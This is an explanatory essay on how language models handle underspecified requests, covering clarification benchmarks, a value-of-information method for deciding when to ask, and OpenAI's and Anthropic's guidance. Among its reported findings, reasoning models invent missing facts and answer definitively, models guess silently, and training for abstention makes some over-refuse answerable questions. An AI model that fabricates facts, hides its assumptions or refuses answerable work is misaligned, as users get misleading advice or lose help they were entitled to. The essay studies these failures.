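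| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Eight of the ten models flagged roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When the models only had to answer the questions, none asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of them. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise ambiguity but do not show it when they answer.

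The models recognised ambiguity less well than those figures suggest, because most of them also flagged many clear questions. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, so its flags barely depended on whether a question was ambiguous. Claude Sonnet separated the two groups best, at 55% and 30%. The prompt may have encouraged false alarms by describing ambiguity and asking for a list of interpretations. Some flags on questions labelled clear may also have been right, since Tang and colleagues found that AmbigQA's labels are often incomplete or wrong.

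Compared with people, the models also attributed ambiguity too often to two things sharing a name, and too rarely to the question not specifying a level of detail. For example, a question about where the First World War was fought could call for a continent, a front or a single battle.

Retrieved passages raised models' average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but no model asked more clarifying questions when given them, and most asked fewer. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question is answerable. A passage about the 2014 film helps answer who played Annie in it but does not show which film the user meant.

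The study does not show how often models made silent assumptions, because a reply that began "Assuming you mean the 2014 film" would count as a plain answer, just like one that gave only the actress's name. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding agents, classes "I will assume the data is sorted" as a failure to clarify. Silent guesses were the most common failure in that test when agents had only one turn. Neither test can show whether users would have been satisfied with a stated assumption.

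### Results on newer models

Most of Su and Cardie's models were old by 2026. Which Claude models they used is also unclear, since they give version 3.5 in the text and version 4.5 in a table. More recent models can find gaps when asked to. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro found every case of missing context or unclear definitions in a set of business tasks. Imprecise wording was harder to detect, and a DeepSeek model found only 55% of those cases.

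*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer models behave without such a prompt. It used a simulated user with a fixed list of preferences, who revealed one only when the model asked about it or got it wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 usually tried to answer straight away. On AmbigQA, GPT-5.4 made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation, and only 32% of its conversations were free of wrong assumptions and repeated or irrelevant questions.

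That 32% is a poor guide to how often real users would get the wrong answer. Dutta and colleagues used each question once for every reading, which turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations. A model that always gives the same answer to a given question can therefore be right the first time in at most 31% of them, however sensible its guesses are. Real users mean the common readings more often than the rare ones. The test also scores a wrong guess the same whether or not the model stated it.

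Dutta and colleagues then tried to make GPT-5.4 ask at better moments. They used IntentSim and had the model ask a clarifying question whenever entropy exceeded 0.5. Wrong assumptions rose slightly on AmbigQA, from 0.81 to 0.86 per conversation, but fell slightly in tests with databases and charts. Telling the model to ask whenever it detected ambiguity cut wrong assumptions to 0.28, but conversations grew from 1.9 to 4.2 turns on average and contained many repeated questions. With a more detailed prompt, which the researchers refined by reviewing 600 conversations, the model averaged 0.68 wrong assumptions and 2.1 turns per conversation. The model could ask more often than it did by default, but it was poor at choosing when to ask.

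### Reasoning models and missing facts

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their final answer, which should give them more opportunity to notice missing information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have underspecified intent, meaning it is unclear what the user wants, while others have underspecified context, meaning a necessary fact is missing. For example, a dog owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight.

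Models did poorly on both kinds, and larger versions of Llama were hardly better than small ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered the rate of abstention by 24% on average. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their intermediate steps, then invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer. Abstention here includes replies that express uncertainty or add caveats, so some stated assumptions might count.

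In *AbstentionBench*, a definite answer could mean that the model did not notice that information was missing, or that it noticed and answered anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two failures in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* by reading the intermediate steps of two open reasoning models, and found that both were common. The models noted the missing information in 45% and 53% of cases but abstained in only 19% and 21%.

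Gu and colleagues trained the models to decide whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. Afterwards, both abstained more than 99% of the time when they noticed that information was missing. One still overlooked the gap in 27% of incomplete questions, and its accuracy on complete questions fell from 97.5% to 93.4%. Training can thus teach a model to report the gaps it notices, but it also makes the model somewhat too cautious.

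*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. Penalising reasoning past that point improved abstention by 14.7% on average and made the reasoning 44% shorter. People did better than reasoning models without this training, but their task was easier because they saw examples first and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable".

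Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that have no valid answer, such as a division by zero. In 11 models, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished impossible questions from answerable ones before the model had written a word. A randomly chosen impossible question scored higher on this pattern than an answerable one about 94% of the time. Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how often some models pointed out the problem. But the pattern was almost unrelated to the one that makes models refuse harmful requests, which may be why the models answered impossible questions anyway.

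All of this is indirect evidence about users' intent. A model can use the rules of arithmetic to detect that a division by zero has no answer, but nothing in the rail question is impossible or even unusual. A model trained to refuse incomplete maths problems might also refuse to compare two train tickets, and for everyday advice, declining to answer is often worse than answering on a stated assumption.

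### Do human ratings teach models to guess?

Su and Cardie suggest that models leave their uncertainty unstated because raters reward answers that look helpful. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* made a similar argument in 2024. In that study, a model classified 600 real chat requests and labelled more than 23% as lacking information important for a good answer. GPT-4 answered most such requests directly, but a short prompt made it more likely to ask for clarification, so inability does not fully explain its default behaviour.

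These findings fit the explanation, but they also fit others, because neither study compared a model before and after it learned from ratings. Kirichenko and colleagues came closer with Tülu 3, an open family of models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. The models first imitated example replies, then learned from comparisons between replies, and finally earned rewards for answers that a program could check.

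The first two stages mostly increased abstention, and the third reduced it. But abstention on questions with underspecified context dropped sharply in the first stage, and Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the example replies included too few such questions. Learning from preferences therefore does not seem to have caused the main losses in this family. Rewards for checkable answers more likely caused the later decline, because a lucky guess earns a reward and a correct remark about missing information usually does not. Other companies' preference data may have different effects.

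Du and Hu's results also suggest that ratings are not the only cause. They compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, the pattern for impossible questions was already present and nearly unrelated to the one for harmful requests. This means ratings did not separate the two patterns, though they may have failed to connect them.

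To test directly whether single-reply ratings teach models to guess, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same requests and vary only what the raters see. Raters would judge only the first reply from one copy, but the whole conversation with the other, after the user had answered any question or corrected any assumption. If single-reply ratings do teach guessing, the first copy should make more unstated assumptions than both the second copy and the original model.

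An easier test would have raters compare two replies of equal length that both recommend the yearly pass, only one of which includes the sentence "I'm assuming you take the train to work most days." If raters usually choose the reply without that sentence, their ratings discourage stated assumptions. If they prefer the reply with it, the cause is probably something else, such as the example replies or the rewards for checkable answers.

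## Deciding whether to assume, ask or answer several ways

A model that notices a gap in a request has to decide whether to assume, ask or answer several ways. Asking about every gap is a poor policy. When Dutta and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ask whenever it detected ambiguity, it made far fewer wrong assumptions, but its conversations more than doubled in length. One way to weigh these effects, taken from decision theory, is to assign a loss to each mistake and each demand on the user's time, then choose the reply with the lowest expected loss.

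### Expected costs for the rail pass

Suppose the model judges from a passenger's message that there is a 70% chance they will make 90 journeys in the next twelve months and a 30% chance they will make 20. Ninety single tickets cost $1,080, so the $600 pass would save a frequent traveller $480. Twenty cost $240, so the pass would cost an occasional traveller $360 extra. If the model silently recommends the pass, the average loss is:

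*0.3 × $360 = $108*

Silently recommending single tickets would cost the user an extra 0.7 × $480 = $336 on average, so the pass is the better guess. Both figures are measured against what the model would recommend if the user had given the number of journeys.

Now suppose that a question costs the user $15 in time and patience, and that the user always answers it correctly. (This figure and the later ones for the user's effort are invented.) Asking then costs $15 whoever the user is, $93 less than the average loss from the silent guess.

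A stated assumption costs $1 to read, and a user who corrects it spends another $5. Let *r* be the correction rate, the share of users for whom the assumption is wrong who notice it and correct it. An occasional traveller then pays $5 with probability *r* and loses $360 with probability 1 − *r*, so the expected cost is:

*$1 + 0.3 × (r × $5 + (1 − r) × $360) = $109 − $106.50 × r*

This comes to $109 if nobody corrects the assumption, a dollar more than guessing silently, and $2.50 if everybody does. It equals the $15 cost of a question when *r* is 94/106.5, so stating the assumption beats asking only if more than about 88% of occasional travellers correct it. A correction rate of 1% is enough to beat guessing silently.

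Giving both answers and saying when each applies may cost even less. If each answer costs the user $1.50 to read, two cost $3, and a user who could have answered a clarifying question can pick the right one. The saving shrinks with each added interpretation, and ten answers cost $15, as much as asking a question.

The average cost also doesn't show how costs are spread across users. At a correction rate of 90%, stating the assumption costs $13.15 per user on average, slightly less than asking. But 97 users in 100 pay $6 or less, and the other three lose $361 each. Asking costs every user $15, including the 70 in 100 for whom the guess was right. A developer who wants to avoid large individual losses could reasonably choose to ask, even though asking costs more on average.

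### When the stakes or the odds change

Let *p* be the probability that the assumption is wrong and *L* the loss in dollars from following the wrong advice. If the prices for the user's effort stay the same, stating beats asking when:

*r > (pL − 14) / (p × (L − 5))*

The table applies this to several cases.

| Chance the assumption is wrong | Loss if wrong | Average loss from a silent guess | Correction rate above which stating beats asking |
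|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $360 | $108 | 88% |
| 10% | $360 | $36 | 62% |
| 5% | $360 | $18 | 23% |
| 3% | $360 | $10.80 | Any |
| 30% | $36 | $10.80 | Any |
| 30% | $3,600 | $1,080 | 99% |

When a silent guess loses only $10.80 on average, a $15 question costs more than the mistakes it prevents. Stating the assumption is then cheaper than asking, however few users correct it, and cheaper than guessing silently if at least about one in ten of the affected users does. When $3,600 is at stake, stating the assumption is a poor substitute for asking unless almost everyone who should object does. The $5 price also assumes that users make the correction before they buy anything, which matters most for irreversible actions.

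The best assumption can be one that is less likely to be true. Suppose there is a 55% chance that the passenger will make only 20 journeys. Recommending the pass would lose the passenger an average of 0.55 × $360 = $198, and recommending single tickets would lose them 0.45 × $480 = $216. The pass is the better recommendation, even though the passenger probably travels rarely, because a frequent traveller without a pass loses more than an occasional traveller with one. Single tickets become the better recommendation only when the chance of 20 journeys exceeds about 57%.

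All of these results depend on the model's own probabilities. Suppose it puts the chance of an occasional traveller at 10% when the true figure is 30%, and 75% of occasional travellers would correct a wrong assumption. By the model's estimate, stating the assumption is better than asking if at least 62% would correct it, so the model states the assumption. This actually costs about $29 on average, while asking would have cost $15.

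Users may also answer a question wrongly. If one in ten occasional travellers does so because they overestimate how often they will travel, asking costs an extra 0.3 × 0.1 × $360 = $10.80 on average. Stating the assumption then becomes the better choice at a correction rate of 78%, down from 88%.

### The value of information

The $108 in the rail example has a name in decision theory. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a fact before deciding. Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a clarifying question in this way:

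*value of a question = expected result of the best action after hearing the answer − expected result of the best action now*

Suppose the model measures results by how much the user saves compared with buying single tickets. If it must answer now, its best option is to recommend the pass, which saves 0.7 × $480 − 0.3 × $360 = $228 on average. If it first learns the number of journeys, it can recommend the pass to frequent travellers and single tickets to everyone else, which saves 0.7 × $480 = $336 on average. Asking therefore saves the user an average of $108 more, or $93 after subtracting the $15 cost of the question.

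A question is useful only if some answer would change what the model does. Suppose the model asks whether the passenger owns a car, and 80% of occasional travellers do, compared with 40% of frequent ones. A "yes" raises the chance that the passenger is an occasional traveller from 30% to 46%, and a "no" lowers it to 12.5%. Both figures are below the 57% threshold, so the model recommends the pass either way. The question is therefore not useful, even though the answer removes about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the user on average.

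A model that always asks the question that most reduces its uncertainty may still ask about the car. If it stops asking once uncertainty falls below a fixed level, it ignores the stakes. The chance that the user is an occasional traveller is 30% whether the pass costs $600 or $6, so the uncertainty, measured as entropy, is the same, but the question is worth asking only if the pass costs $600.

### Applying the calculation to language models

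The rail example supplies the probabilities and losses that a model would normally have to estimate. In work from September 2026, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, present a method called REVOIR that has the model make these estimates itself. It needs no further training and works in three steps:

1. The model writes down several things the user might want and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
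2. It drafts possible questions, imagines how a user with each aim would reply, drafts the answer it would then give, and scores that answer against the aim.
3. It asks the best question if doing so is worth more than answering immediately, after subtracting the cost of the words the user would have to read and write.

REVOIR also allows for users who correct an answer without being asked, which most earlier methods ignore. It compares two quantities:

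*value of asking = expected result after the user's reply − cost of the question and reply*

*value of acting = expected result now + expected further result after a correction − cost of the correction*

In the rail example, the model should ask if the user cannot correct the advice, because a silent guess loses $108 on average. It should answer and state its assumption if every occasional traveller would correct that assumption, because the expected cost of answering is then $2.50.

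Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the method on CondAmbigQA, which contains 2,000 ambiguous questions and the conditions under which each answer is right. One language model played the user, and another scored the final answer between 0 and 1. In one version the conversation ended when the assistant answered, and in the other the simulated user could correct the answer. In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was acceptable.

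The alternatives to REVOIR included answering directly, prompting the model to reason before choosing whether to ask, taking a majority vote over several such attempts, and fine-tuning a model to ask. Two others used REVOIR's list of possible aims. One chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty, while still applying a penalty for the words used, and the other kept asking until uncertainty had fallen far enough.

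With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR gave better answers than any version of the reason-first prompt, which rarely asked anything. The two uncertainty-based methods were about as accurate as REVOIR when the user could not make corrections, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Comparing REVOIR with these two methods is the most informative test of the value of information, because they differed mainly in how they decided what to ask and when to stop. Judging a question by the value of the user's reply, instead of the uncertainty it removed, led to fewer questions but not noticeably better answers.

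When users could correct the assistant, REVOIR was more accurate than every alternative. In a test with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it was also the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell when corrections were allowed. It relied on the user to object where that took less effort, whereas the other methods kept asking questions and received corrections as well.

More reasoning did not have the same effect. At reasoning settings above "low", GPT-5.4-mini with the ordinary prompt asked very few questions, and its accuracy did not rise steadily with effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that the model uses the extra reasoning to write a better answer based on the interpretation it has already chosen. That fits the earlier finding that reasoning models often invent a missing fact.

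The second test, ADAPT, simulates a kitchen in which an agent must carry out requests such as preparing an omelette for breakfast. The user has preferences that the request leaves out, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the agent satisfies. When REVOIR had examples of users' preferences to draw on, it scored 58.8% for users in those examples and 56.0% for new users. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions scored about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

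REVOIR beat an agent that always asked by about 6 points. Without the examples it only matched that agent, but it asked one eleventh as many questions. The test put almost no penalty on questions, so REVOIR stopped asking because it expected no further benefit, not to save the user's time. Some of its advantage must come from keeping an explicit list of what the user might want, since the results depended substantially on how the model updated that list.

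The method looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that helps mainly by making a second question useful. Like any method that compares readings, it also assigns no value to asking about an aim that is not on its list.

The simulated users' corrections are a harder problem for everyday advice, because these users know which question they meant and can tell when an answer addresses a different one. An occasional traveller who reads "Buy the yearly pass" can't correct the mistake unless the model says it assumed frequent travel. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that REVOIR also works well with an inattentive simulated user, but they did not compare answers with and without stated assumptions, and they leave tests with real people to future work.

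### Learning to ask better questions

Early methods separated the decision to ask from the choice of question. CLAM, from 2022, first classifies a request as ambiguous or clear, then prompts the model to write a clarifying question if the request is ambiguous. Pranav M R and colleagues at MIT, BITS Pilani and Dartmouth point out that CLAM makes both choices from a few examples in its prompt, without optimising them for the final result. In October 2026, they trained a model on how much its questions improved the outcome.

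The researchers started with very detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into details, hid one to 15 of them and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A second model played a user who knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asked one question for each hidden detail and then wrote a description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details that this description contained.

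On 78 new images, the model recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% after. When it had to write a description without asking anything, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after. The improvement therefore came from the questions and how the model used the replies, not from better guessing.

Training did not teach the model when to stop asking questions. When it could decide how many to ask, it stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer details, depending on the model version and the simulated user. The researchers also trained a version with simulated users who might lose patience at any moment, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. When tested with impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the model trained with patient users.

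Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the trained and untrained models with 76 people in a preregistered study. Each participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching picture, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they wished, up to 15. They did this for six photographs, three with each model. They saw none of the resulting pictures until they had finished answering. The table gives averages per picture.

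| Measure | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the picture made from the final description with one made from the participant's first request, on a scale where identical images score 1. The gain was small with both models, but almost twice as large with the trained one. The trained model had a clear advantage when participants answered three to five questions, but the study found no significant difference when they answered none or one.

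The study measures the quality of questions more directly than the decision to ask. Both models asked at every turn until the person stopped them, and neither answered on a stated assumption. The reward also gave every hidden detail the same weight, so recovering the colour of a curtain counted as much as the main subject. The rankings did not change when the researchers weighted details by estimated importance. Participants could look at the photograph throughout, which gave them a definite aim that someone choosing a train ticket may lack.

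### How people respond to questions

The participants' behaviour gives some idea of how much questioning users will tolerate. Half the time they answered three or fewer questions, although a better picture could earn them a $2 bonus. Users without that incentive may stop sooner. The participants answered fewer questions from the trained model, and Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that people stop once they feel they have communicated enough.

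The number of questions is a crude measure of the user's effort. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer, but the whole task took about a minute and a half less. One precise question that takes a few sentences to answer may be less work than three short ones. The study did not measure how tiring or annoying participants found either model.

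It does suggest that $15 is a high price for a question. Participants earned $12 an hour, so an average round with the trained model took about $1.47 of paid time, including writing the request and answering nearly three questions. If every price for effort in the rail example were a tenth as high, with $1.50 to answer a question, 10 cents to read an assumption and 50 cents to correct it, stating an assumption would beat asking only if the correction rate were above 99%. The higher price makes more sense when a question interrupts other work, or when the user may leave without getting an answer.

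### Arguments for each default

One reason to ask first is that a question is a small and fairly predictable burden, while a wrong assumption can do far more harm and may never be noticed. The users who most need to correct an assumption are often the least able to see that it matters. Questions can also help people notice what they have left out. In one study, participants omitted details even while looking at a photograph, then supplied them when asked better questions.

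Pranav M R and colleagues add that a model that doesn't know the user's preferences may base its choice on something irrelevant. They cite an experiment in which language models chose between products with matching prices and ratings. Nudges, or small changes in how the options were presented, easily swayed many of the models, but an explicit profile of the user suppressed the effect.

One reason to assume and proceed is that most users have the common aim, so a question only takes up their time, and someone who asks a chatbot dozens of things a day would face many such questions. An answer can also help users discover what they want better than a question can. Ben may not know whether he would pay $120 for convenience until he reads a recommendation to buy single tickets and finds that he dislikes it. REVOIR's results support assuming and proceeding where corrections are reliable and take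 little effort. REVOIR also outperformed the agent that always asked, which suggests that extra questions do not necessarily improve the outcome even when they take almost no effort.

These arguments differ mostly in their figures for the correction rate and the cost of a question. That cost varies from person to person, which is a good reason to let users set it. If 60% of occasional travellers would correct the assumption, stating it costs $45.10 on average. No wording would then suit both a patient user for whom a question costs $5 and a hurried one for whom it costs $60. The model should ask the patient user and state its assumption to the hurried one.

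REVOIR already accepts such a setting. Developers or users can give it one budget of words for the assistant's messages and another for the user's, and messages within the budget count as free. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues varied these budgets and subtracted a penalty from the accuracy score for every question or correction. With the best budget for each penalty, REVOIR beat the alternatives for nearly all penalties above zero. A-MPQC, a system for design work described by Pranav M R and colleagues, adapts as the user answers or rejects its questions. It can switch between open, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which take different amounts of effort.

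A setting that records how much the user minds questions would be more useful than a simple switch between "ask me" and "don't ask me". A user who turns questions off while looking for a recipe has not agreed to let the model guess about a mortgage. With the first kind of setting, the model can still ask when thousands of dollars depend on the answer. It would still have to estimate for itself how likely its assumption is to be wrong.

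### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI treated misreading a request as a safety problem before it published the October 2025 guidance on stating assumptions. The February version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". It lists this under misaligned goals, where the assistant pursues the wrong objective, and treats errors in execution separately. The October guidance makes an exception for assumptions that could do too much harm, so it is close to a rule for minimizing expected loss, though it doesn't assign numbers.

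On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. OpenAI defines the first as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them" (quoted in Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions.

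A model that looks beyond a user's words could easily make more silent assumptions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. The model should consider how the user might react to relevant facts or more time to think, and it may raise these points. It should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made.

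So a model may predict that Ben would pay $120 for convenience if he thought about it, and may tell him about the pass, but it should not choose the pass for him based on that prediction.

The revision also contains a new subsection called "Consider context carefully", about using earlier conversations, stored memories, files and the results of tools. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article for IT professionals, summarises several of its principles:

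- The model should weigh the benefit of using a piece of context against the risk that it is outdated or misread.
- It should not turn a one-time request into a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred.
- When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, it should disclose its assumption or ask, and not decide silently.

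An agent that pays bills automatically, for instance, should ask before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. Preferences a model has inferred must never override explicit instructions from someone of equal or higher authority. The third principle also resembles Alpay and Alpay's proposal to label each stored note with its origin. KIberblick does not mention whether the 2025 examples about Rochester and the Giants remain in the document.

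Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who compared the two versions, considers them similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz welcomes the longer discussion of following the spirit as well as the letter of an instruction, which includes covering several readings where possible and checking with people who might not endorse their request on reflection. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

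In the case of the changed bank details, a question takes the user a few seconds and a payment to a fraudster may never be recovered, so asking is almost always better. The choice is harder with the rail passenger who has a 10% chance of losing $360, because the better reply depends on how many people would correct the assumption.

Mowshowitz also objects that the new version's list of risks replaces misaligned goals and execution errors with a single category for failures that originate with the model. The distinction matters in practice for incomplete requests. An agent that deletes the wrong file by mistake needs to work more carefully, but one that misunderstood "clean up" may carry out every step correctly and still do damage. Only the second agent could have avoided the damage by stating its assumption.

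Anthropic's constitution addresses similar questions with fewer rules. Under it, Claude should interpret a user's immediate desire neither too literally nor too liberally, and use its own judgement about when to guess and when to ask. Mowshowitz sees a growing contrast between OpenAI, which relies on principles and rules of action, and Anthropic, which emphasises character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI removed passages about curiosity and love of humanity as though they were matters of style.

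Judgement has an advantage for incomplete requests because no list of examples can cover every combination of odds and stakes. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a silent guess was a lapse or a reasonable decision not to bother the user. OpenAI's rule is easier to check in clear cases, though someone still has to decide what counts as "unclear" or "costly". OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the company's tests of how well they do.

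By Mowshowitz's account, OpenAI wants models to work what they know about a user into their answers silently or naturally when possible, but to disclose or ask in unclear cases. These two instructions are in some tension. If a model recommends the pass because of a remembered daily commute and doesn't mention the commute, the reply reads more smoothly, but a passenger who has since changed jobs gets no chance to object. The second instruction helps only if the model detects that the memory may be out of date.

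The rule, as KIberblick summarises it, also treats stating an assumption and asking about it as interchangeable. They have the same effect only if the user reads the stated assumption and acts on it. For the passenger with a 30% chance of making 20 journeys, asking costs $15, while a stated assumption that nobody corrects costs $109.

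## Writing the assumption and what would change the answer

A stated assumption protects the occasional traveller only if it says what decides between the two tickets, specifically enough for the traveller to check. "This depends on your travel habits" doesn't say which habits matter, so the traveller has nothing to check. Military planners and intelligence analysts also advise people who cannot see the assumptions behind the advice, and they have written procedures for stating them that a language model can adapt.

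### Choosing which assumptions to state

A model can find the load-bearing assumptions in its answer in five steps:

1. Draft an answer and list what it depends on.
2. Replace one item on the list with a plausible alternative, leave the others alone, and answer again. Repeat for each item.
3. Keep the items that reverse the answer or change it materially.
4. Rank them by the probability that the assumption is wrong, multiplied by what the mistake would cost the user.
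5. State the first, and add a second or third only if it is worth the user's attention.

Dewar, Builder and colleagues describe a similar test in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), which the research institute RAND developed for the US Army. They call an assumption important if its negation would significantly change the plan. The assumption that the Army would have allies was unimportant because, although the Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside other countries' forces, it could fight alone in some conflict without changing how it operated. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important because the plan relied on them. Dewar calls important assumptions "load-bearing" in a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002).

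The alternative in the second step should be specific. *Assumption Surfacing*, a short guide to a similar exercise, recommends writing a counter-assumption beside each assumption. The counter-assumption need not be the exact negation. A model can calculate with "the passenger will make 20 journeys" but not with "the passenger will not make 90 journeys".

Suppose the model has drafted "Buy the yearly pass" for the passenger who will probably make 90 journeys. The pass is not refundable and has no student discount. The probabilities in the table are invented.

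| Assumption | Alternative | Cheaper ticket under the alternative | Chance of the alternative | Loss from buying the pass | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 journeys a year | 20 journeys a year | Single tickets | 30% | $360 | $108 |
| Same job all year | Leaves after four months and stops travelling | Single tickets | 10% | $240 | $24 |
| Full fare of $12 | Student fare of $6 | Single tickets | 10% | $60 | $6 |
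| Fare stays at $12 | Fare rises to $13 | The pass | 50% | None | None |
| Wants to save money | Would pay extra for convenience | The pass | 10% | None | None |

The third step removes the last two assumptions. Ben's preference for convenience decided the answer when he expected to make 40 journeys, but at 90 the pass is both cheaper and more convenient, so his preference no longer affects the answer. The model can look up whether the pass is valid at rush hour, so it doesn't list that as an assumption.

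When Dewar and colleagues need to shorten a list, they also multiply importance by probability and call the product risk. They advise against shortening the list too early. The disappearance of the military threat in Europe once looked unlikely enough to remove, and then it happened. A model can keep a long list for its own checks and show the user a short one.

The list for the user should be short because each extra sentence may distract from the one that matters most. Suppose 60% of occasional travellers would correct the assumption about the number of journeys. If a correction costs $5, as before, a sentence about student fares can save at most 10% × ($60 − $5) = $5.50 per user on average. If adding that sentence lowers the 60% correction rate to 50%, it costs 0.3 × 0.1 × ($360 − $5) = $10.65 per user on average, so the model should leave it out.

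A long list may also make an answer look better supported than it is. The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) describes an experiment in which eight experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 past races. Each predicted every race four times, using the 5, 10, 20 and 40 pieces of information he considered most useful. Their average accuracy stayed the same, but all of them grew steadily more confident. The parallel with chatbots is loose, since the handicappers were making predictions and a chatbot's user is reading advice.

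The same handbook gives a reason to rerun the answer with each item changed, instead of asking the model which items mattered. In several studies, experts such as stock market analysts judged many cases and then explained how much weight they gave to each factor. A statistical model fitted to their decisions always described their decision-making more accurately than they did. The experts overrated minor factors and underrated the few that dominated. Language models may also misdescribe how they reach their answers, but researchers have to test that separately.

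Changing one item at a time can miss combinations that change the answer. The pass is cheaper than single tickets if the passenger makes 60 journeys at $12, which cost $720, or 90 journeys at a discounted fare of $9, which cost $810. But 60 journeys at $9 cost only $540, which is less than the pass. When two items are multiplied together, as the fare and the number of journeys are, the model should also vary them together.

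### Finding assumptions that nobody wrote down

The first step is harder than it looks, because the most dangerous assumptions often seem too obvious to list. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind a draft of the Army's future doctrine, eight of which its documents did not state. Of the nine examples they printed, arguably only the unstated ones passed their test of importance. In an everyday example from Dewar's book, someone planning a romantic dinner at a seafood restaurant checks the weather, the traffic and the reservation, but never considers whether the other person eats seafood.

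Intelligence analysts use an exercise called the key assumptions check. According to the guide *Key Assumptions Check*, they write down their current conclusion, list every premise it depends on, including the unstated ones, and challenge each one. The exercise is most useful at the start of a project, before a group settles into one way of thinking.

People often mistakenly fill gaps in their knowledge with their own point of view. *Keeping an Open Mind*, another chapter of the CIA handbook, gives an example from 1977, when US agencies had evidence of what appeared to be a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed the evidence because they could not think of an enemy against whom South Africa could use a nuclear weapon. A language model can make a similar mistake by treating every user like the people who wrote most of its training text. Models did this when they mistook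 Korean bags of road sand for safety markers.

The chapter also suggests imagining that a perfect source has declared an assumption wrong, then inventing a story that explains how. A model could apply this to its draft by imagining that the passenger bought the pass and regretted it. Perhaps they changed jobs, their employer began to pay for tickets, or they bought the pass for a route they rarely use. The model can then add the assumption each story contradicts to its list and test it like the others.

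### Turning an assumption into a change condition

If the model writes only "I'm assuming you commute", a passenger who goes to the office one day a week still doesn't know which ticket to buy. With a change condition, the passenger can see where the answer switches. To find it, the model chooses the quantity that decides the answer and calculates the value at which both options are equally good. For the rail pass, that value is 50 journeys ($600 ÷ $12), so the change condition for the advice to buy it is "fewer than 50 one-way journeys in the next twelve months". A change condition resembles a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have reversed an automated decision about someone.

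The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave a general account of such conditions in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In his best-known example, the data is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the claim is that Harry is presumably a British subject. The step between them relies on a warrant, the general rule that people born in Bermuda are usually British subjects. The claim includes the qualifier "presumably" because the rule has exceptions, which Toulmin calls rebuttals. For example, the claim fails if both of Harry's parents were foreigners or if he has become an American citizen.

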